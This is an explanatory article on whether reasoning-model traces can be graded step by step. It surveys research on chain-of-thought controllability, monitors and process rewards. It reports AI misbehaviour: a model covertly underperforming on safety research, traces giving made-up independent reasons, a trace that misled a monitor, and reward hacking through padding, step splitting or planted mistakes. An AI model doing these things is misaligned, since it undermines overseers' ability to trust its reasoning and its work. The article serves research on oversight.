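Developers can check whether a trace is worth grading by running the same problems with the trace switched off. If success falls from 90% to 20%, the model needs the trace, though the test doesn't show which steps it needs. If success falls only to 88%, the steps may contribute little to the answer, and approving them is weak evidence about how the model reached it. Outside researchers can't run this test on Astra, because OpenAI has no current plans to offer the model with reasoning switched off.

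### How far models can control what they write

The other proxy, control over the trace, looked reassuring in March 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired an ordinary test question with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. The then-current frontier models followed the trace instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time.

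The models usually understood the instruction. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it several times, noted the mistake, and then used it four more times. The highest score for following such instructions in the reasoning was 36.1%, by the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the instructions applied to the final answer, the models scored between 37.8% and 69.3%. The difference suggested that models could not yet shape their reasoning to instructions the way they could their answers.

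In September, OpenAI reported very different results for Astra:

| Model | Traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra's 60.9% is not directly comparable with the 15.4% from March. The March scores average over traces of every length, while the September scores cover one band of fairly short traces, which are easier to control. The September scores also leave out the coding and tool-use tasks. The three models in the table can be compared fairly, and the increase among them is large. It appears in all three question sets OpenAI used and for all eight types of instruction.

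The effect of reinforcement learning on control also seems to have changed. In March, one small model's control fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. Astra's control rose during its reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why. Pachocki and colleagues list reinforcement learning and training data written by other models among the things that can increase control.

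Two of Astra's published traces show this control. In one, Astra is given a physics question and told to alternate capital and lowercase letters. It works through the calculation in that style and picks the right option. In the other, Astra is asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It describes a mug on a sunlit desk and then answers correctly. The physics trace may well contain the working, but the desk trace cannot, so no grader could learn from it how the model found the name.

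However, recalling a name doesn't take a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, as the serial-computation argument would predict for hard tasks. Control over wording is also different from skill at deception. The business magazine Inc. Russia, reporting on the November study, says models with more control were no better at evading monitors in separate tests.

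Step grading can become less informative even if the model never tries to evade oversight. Suppose that half of a model's answers come from sound internal reasoning and half from guesswork. Sound reasoning produces a trace with clean steps 90% of the time, and guesswork does so 30% of the time. A clean trace then raises the probability that the answer came from sound reasoning from 50% to 75%. If the model learns to write well enough that guesswork produces clean steps 80% of the time, a clean trace raises that probability only to 53%, even though the grader judges every step correctly in both cases.

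The model may have learned to write steps it didn't use for innocent reasons. For example, a user might ask for three short steps, or the training data might contain many tidy textbook solutions. If the model works out 41 in some other way and then writes a neat derivation for the reader, it isn't deliberately deceiving anyone. The derivation may even be a good explanation of why 41 is right, but it doesn't record how the model reached that answer.

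### Grading a step and catching misconduct

A monitor looking for misconduct needs only one revealing sentence, such as a coding model writing that it will fake the test results, even if half of the remaining trace has no effect on the answer. Someone grading steps to learn how the model reached its answer needs to know much more, because if the steps omit even one thing that influenced the answer, the grades can still mislead when each of them is correct.

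OpenAI's monitorability evaluations from December 2025 come closest to testing both. There are 13 evaluations of three kinds, run in 24 environments. Some introduce a hint or another change and test whether a monitor can tell that it affected the answer. Others test whether a monitor can predict a property of the output, such as cheating on a coding task. The third kind, called process evaluations, uses problems with only a few valid routes to the answer, such as proofs that need certain theorems. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.

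Monitors that read the trace did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, and longer traces were easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, while being easier to monitor. Choosing the smaller model means using more computation or accepting slightly lower ability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Asking the model a follow-up question about its answer also helped, mostly because of the new trace and less because of the reply.

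These results support the view that traces contain information about how a model reached its answer. But identifying which theorem a model used is easier than establishing that each line of the argument contributed to the answer. A monitor can recognise the theorem from a passing mention, even if the model relied on it before writing anything.

In the same evaluations, much of the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol closed when Astra wrote longer traces, but not in a test that paired a health question with a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, and Astra gave what looked like independent reasons for them in its trace. A monitor should detect the patient's influence, but a step grader could judge every medical statement correctly and still be wrong about why the model answered as it did.

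Earlier models did this too. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava objected in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed to mention the hint were faithful by other measures. If they are right, some of these steps did help produce the answer and the trace omitted only what prompted them, which would be a smaller problem for grading steps than for monitoring the model.

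Sometimes a model underperforms without writing a faulty step. According to an OpenAI report that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra did worse work on safety research than on matching tasks, but in most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, its trace contained no obvious decision to underperform. More often, the trace contained a brief ethical doubt. A monitor can treat that doubt as a warning sign, but a grader that checks for correctness has no error to mark.

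A trace can even make a monitor worse. Exame reports a simulated security test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to spot violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also read the full trace. OpenAI didn't give the number of cases, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It also gave no reason for the effect, but the trace may have supplied a plausible explanation for each suspicious action. A monitor can guard against this by judging the actions before reading the trace. A step grader has no evidence independent of the trace unless it can run the steps, check them against a record of the model's actions, or change them and see whether the answer changes too.

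## What happens when steps are rewarded in training?

A grader can judge a step most reliably by checking it against something outside the trace. Chess makes this possible because a program can compare a model's claims about a position with the rules and a strong chess engine's evaluation. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used chess to test whether training can produce both right answers and sound reasoning, using a method they call verifiable process supervision.

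### Chess claims that a program can check

Kim and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and a Llama model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They first fine-tuned both on 10,000 analyses in a fixed format. Each analysis lists three candidate moves and, for each move, any capture or check, a likely continuation, and an estimate of the player's chance of winning. Because each claim appears in a set place, a program can find the claims without anyone having to decide where a step begins.

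In the reinforcement learning that followed, the reward was

R = R_form + R_acc + λ Σ wₖrₖ

R_form rewards following the format, R_acc rewards a good move, and rₖ is a score from 0 to 1 for each type of claim. The weights wₖ add up to 1 and shift during training towards the types of claim the model gets wrong most. A claimed chance of winning earns full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's figure, about half if it is 5 points off, and nothing if it is more than 10 points off.

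| Model and training | Best move chosen | Average error in claimed chance of winning | Move agrees with the model's own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, format only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Qwen, format, then answer reward | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Qwen, format, then answer and step rewards | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
| Llama, format only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
| Llama, format, then answer reward | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
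| Llama, format, then answer and step rewards | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

With the answer reward alone, the Llama model chose much better moves, but nearly 70% of them contradicted its own analysis. Step rewards almost eliminated the contradictions without lowering accuracy. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that answer rewards might lead to such contradictions because they don't distinguish an answer the model derived from one it found by guessing and checking. The paper doesn't test this in training.

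The table may overstate the damage, because a missing claim counts as an error of 100 points. A model that stopped estimating its chances would score worse than one that estimated them badly. The step-rewarded models also had an advantage because they were trained on the quantities in the last two columns. As a more independent check, Kim and colleagues asked three language models to rate the reasoning on a five-point scale. They compared each step-rewarded model with an equally accurate model that had trained on answer rewards without learning the format. The step-rewarded models scored higher, 3.42 to 2.58 for Qwen and 3.27 to 2.27 for Llama. But the raters' instructions favoured reasoning that named moves and stated chances of winning, and the format supplies both.

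The method also worked on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a Qwen model of 0.6 billion parameters. Accuracy was 76.0% with the answer reward alone and 76.3% with step rewards added. Adding step rewards raised the share of correct calculations from 65.8% to 90.5%, and the share of traces whose conclusion matched the final answer from 62.1% to 88.9%. The paper's figures show that answer rewards slightly improved the arithmetic over format training alone, from 63.8% to 65.8%, although its abstract says they made it worse.

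A step can be wrong even when its arithmetic is correct. In the trace about multiples of 3 and 5, Step 2 wrongly uses 33 + 20 − 6 for the count, but it would pass an arithmetic check because the result is 47, as stated.

Kim and colleagues also tried using GPT-4o-mini to score the chess reasoning during training. Two other language models rated the resulting traces 2.25 and 2.65 overall, while both had given 2.71 to traces from a model trained on answer rewards alone. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini's scores had learned to think out loud in an informal style, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4o-mini scored self-questioning highly because it resembled careful reasoning. Rewarding backtracking carries the same risk, since a grader may reward text that only sounds like a correction.

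### Rewarding the good beginning of a failed attempt

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a PRM only to find the first mistake in responses with wrong answers. A response with the right answer gets a reward of 1, even if some of its steps are wrong. In a response with a wrong answer, the text before the first mistake gets 0.5 and the rest gets 0. Training then subtracts the average reward for the group of responses to the same question.

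Suppose one of eight responses is right, and the first 40% of each wrong response earns the 0.5. Each wrong response then averages 0.2, and the group averages 0.3. The right response scores +0.7 throughout, while the wrong responses score +0.2 before their first mistake and −0.3 after it. If four of the eight are right, the group average rises to 0.6, and the score before the first mistake falls to −0.1. For the most capable of their three models, the researchers raised any negative score before the first mistake to zero.

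Two Qwen base models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen with its reasoning mode switched off were trained on problems from MATH. They had to number their steps. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM scored each step, and the first step to score below 0.8 counted as the first mistake. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics tests.

| Reward | 4B base | 8B base | 4B instruction-tuned |
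|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, standard GRPO | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Answer only, without dividing by the standard deviation | 34.0% | 37.0% | 43.3% |
| Answer mixed with the average step score | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Answer plus good beginnings | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

The new method also skips the division by the standard deviation, so the fairest comparison is with the second row, which it beats by 1.0 to 1.5 points. Using the same PRM's scores directly as part of the reward did worse than ignoring them. The researchers didn't measure whether the reasoning became sounder.

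Liu, Yu and colleagues first rewarded everything before the first mistake, which taught the 4-billion-parameter base model to split its work into more and more steps. In one example, it used 26 steps for a problem that a later version solved in four. Splitting a long step that contains a mistake leaves more correct steps before the mistake, and these were rewarded. The researchers reduced the splitting by withholding the reward from the last stretch before the mistake, which raised average accuracy from 34.4% to 35.4%.

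The PRM found the exact first mistake in 63% of a set of wrong solutions. It stopped too early in 25%, too late in 7%, and found no mistake in the rest. The researchers treat stopping early as harmless because no wrong step is then rewarded, though some correct steps go unrewarded.

A model that makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer keeps its full reward. If the model corrects a mistake but then fails for another reason, the method penalizes the correction more than answer rewards alone would. If the example trace had contained another error in Step 5 and ended with 43, only Step 1 would count as a good beginning. The correction in Step 4 would score −0.3 in the group above, the same as the mistake in Step 2. With answer rewards alone, it would score −0.125 because the group average would be lower. A successful correction also gains less with this method, +0.7 instead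 of +0.875.

It is unclear how often these models could have recovered from their mistakes. For each AIME 2025 question, the researchers took the wrong responses among 32 attempts, cut each one just before its first mistake, and had the model continue 32 times. Of the 30 questions, this solved eight that every original attempt had missed. But a question could get up to 1,024 continuations, compared with 32 full attempts, so part of the benefit may come from extra tries. The researchers did not test continuations from just after the mistake, which would have shown how often the model could repair it.

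The paper's theory assumes that a model cannot recover from a wrong step. It uses a tree of two-way choices in which only one path of H steps is correct. Ignoring smaller factors, learning from answers takes at least about 2ᴴ/H attempts, while learning from good beginnings takes about H. For 20 steps, that is more than 50,000 attempts compared with about 20. The advantage of learning from good beginnings could be much smaller for a model that can go back.

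### Rewarding steps alone in a very small model

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compared process, outcome and mixed rewards in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. The model trained on GSM8K, where each problem comes with a worked solution. The process reward was the share of the model's steps whose results matched a calculation in that solution. The model incurred a penalty if it wrote more than 1.5 times as many steps as the solution had.

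| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | not reported |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

A trace is valid if it has no contradictions, invalid transformations or unsupported jumps. Rewarding only the steps produced the most correct answers and the fewest valid traces, although the abstract describes these traces as more valid than those from answer rewards. Traces from step rewards were also the longest, and 64% of their steps matched the worked solution, compared with 77% for answer rewards. GPT-4o often found contradictions in the traces from step rewards.

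The validity figures come from only 45 problems, so 22% is 10 traces and 40% is 18. Each reward had only one training run, which may explain why 10% process reward unexpectedly did worse than none. The "steps only" reward usually rewarded the answer too, since the last calculation in a GSM8K solution is usually the answer.

Rewarding steps for matching a worked solution discourages backtracking. If the solution to the example problem consisted of Steps 1 and 5, two of the full trace's five steps would match, and it would score 0.4 before any penalty for length. A trace that went straight from the counts to 41 would score 1. A sound solution that took a different route could score close to zero.

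### A deductive task where step rewards taught nothing

In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) tried many step rewards and found none that worked. They trained three Qwen models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on two tasks. The first is to work out the price of a dish from a chain of equations mixed with irrelevant ones, or to answer "Unknown" if a needed equation is missing. The second is to decide whether a conclusion follows from a long chain of logical rules.

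The team divided traces at sentence endings, line breaks or explicit step tags. They scored the steps using a language model's judgement, rule-based matching of intermediate values, or measures of the model's uncertainty. They rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately in some versions and combined the two rewards in others. They give no figures for any of this, so readers cannot tell whether the scores were poor or the models rarely wrote a step worth rewarding.

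Answer rewards failed on the price task too. Half of its questions are unanswerable, and all three models learned to reply "Unknown" every time, which scored exactly 50%. On the logic task, they reached 50%, 61% and 78%.

Adding a correct worked solution to each group of responses helped, by ensuring that training always had a success to compare with the failures. The 1.7-billion-parameter model then reached 99.3% on the price task. Starting with easier problems brought it to 97.1%. Before training, none of the models had solved even 1% of the answerable price questions, so a shortage of successes was probably a large part of the problem. In principle, step rewards should help here, because a failed attempt can still contain good steps. But Liu, Dhole and colleagues found it extremely hard to design a suitable reward for each step, and any plausible design worked only for one kind of task.

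### What the labelling rules pay for

Suppose a developer gives one point for each step labelled correct, and compares the example trace with two other responses. One stops after Step 2 and answers 47. The other goes straight from the counts in Step 1 to an answer of 41.

| Response | First-error rule | Rule that pays for corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at 47 | 1 | 1 |
| Writes 47, then corrects it to 41 | 1 | 3 |
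| Goes straight to 41 | 2 | 2 |

Under the first-error rule, Steps 4 and 5 earn nothing, so correcting the 47 doesn't increase the model's step reward. If the developer averages the labels instead of adding them, the correction lowers the reward, because the full trace averages 0.2 and a trace that stops before the correction averages 0.5. A separate reward for a correct final answer would give the model a reason to continue.

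A rule that rewards corrections has the opposite problem. The trace with the mistake scores higher than the flawless one, so a model could increase its reward by writing 47 on purpose and then correcting it. Rewarding the final answer doesn't help, since both responses reach 41. Subtracting a point for each wrong step would reduce the example trace's score to 1 point, and the flawless response would then score higher. Rewarding step value would also work, because the value lost through a deliberate mistake would cancel the value gained by correcting it.

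Evidence that models learn either habit is thin. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper on models that answer the same question twice, models given ordinary training stopped correcting their answers, even with a reward designed to encourage correction. That resembles what the first-error rule might cause, but the experiment didn't use the rule. Zhang and colleagues' conditional rewards, which are also based on the assumption that a solution can't recover from an error, made reflective phrases more common. None of these experiments tested the effect directly by counting the corrections that a reasoning model makes under each rule.

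*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) warns that if a developer rewards only the improvement between two attempts, a model may make its first attempt worse on purpose. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) train a model to answer a question, argue against its answer, judge that argument and answer again.

Under their scoring, a model can't gain by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. A model that is right both times and correctly rejects a bad objection gets 1 for each answer and 0.4 for the ruling, or 2.4 in total. If the first answer and the objection are both wrong, a right final answer counts double, so with 0.4 for the ruling the total is again 2.4. First answers did not become less accurate with this scoring. However, these were separate answers, and a mistake inside a single trace is harder to identify and penalize.

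Abbasloo and Cheng also found that training for accuracy alone increasingly produced responses in which the model abandoned a correct answer and later returned to it. A reward based only on the final answer scores these responses the same as direct solutions.

Padding is better documented than planted mistakes. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that repeat early steps to collect partial credit, and subtracts 0.3 from the reward when a response loops without reaching the answer. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that wrote critiques learned to repeat the same critique many times, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

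*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar split between reward and accuracy in an agent that earned separate points for good behaviour. Its remedy is to award those points only when the answer is right. *SAIL-RL* (2025) does the same by multiplying the scores for reasoning and answer, so a zero for either makes the product zero. Both methods stop a model from earning step rewards on a wrong answer, but they don't prevent planted mistakes, and they give up the partial credit for failed attempts that Liu, Yu and colleagues found useful.

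Another solution is to teach a model to correct mistakes without rewarding it for making them. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) shows a model a flawed beginning followed by a good continuation, and trains it only on the continuation. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains a model to prefer a corrected step over the next wrong one. Both supply the mistake in advance, so the model can't get more reward by making one. Neither shows how to score the mistakes a model makes while exploring in reinforcement learning.

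Even a reward that avoids all these exploits may make the model harder to monitor. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that strong training pressure on traces, and sometimes on outputs alone, has made traces less revealing.

### Why the results conflict

The scoring method has the clearest effect, because some comparisons keep the model and task the same. In chess, checking claims with a program improved the reasoning, but rewarding a language model's opinion of the reasoning did not. In the mathematics experiments, a PRM helped when it only located the first mistake and hurt when its scores were used directly in the reward. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise treats learned step scores as prone to bias and exploitation, and focuses on combining them with reliable answer checks.

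Keeping an answer reward may matter too. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, replacing a tenth of the process reward with an answer reward raised the share of valid traces from 22% to 60% and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. This result is based on a small number of traces, but it fits the chess experiment, where the model was always rewarded for choosing a good move as well as for describing it correctly.

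Model size alone can't explain why the studies disagree about accuracy. Kim and colleagues and Palandye and colleagues both used GSM8K and models of about half a billion parameters, yet step rewards added 0.3 points in Kim and colleagues' experiment and ten in Palandye and colleagues'. Kim and colleagues used a newer model that reached 76% with answer rewards alone, compared with 54% for the older one, so it may have had less to gain. Their step reward also checked whether the arithmetic was correct, while Palandye and colleagues' checked whether the steps followed a worked solution, which gives a weak model much more guidance towards the answer.

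The deductive tasks show that step rewards don't always help a model that starts out weak. A true step in a word problem usually brings the answer closer, but in the price task a model can correctly work out the price of a dish that has nothing to do with the question. Rewarding true steps may therefore teach it to make calculations that don't help answer the question.

The responses in these experiments were also easier to grade step by step than ordinary reasoning traces. The chess models followed a template, the mathematics models numbered their steps in responses of at most 4,096 tokens, and the smallest model was limited to 1,024. These constraints make steps easier to find and score, and leave less room for the long detours and late corrections that make a reasoning model's trace hard to grade.
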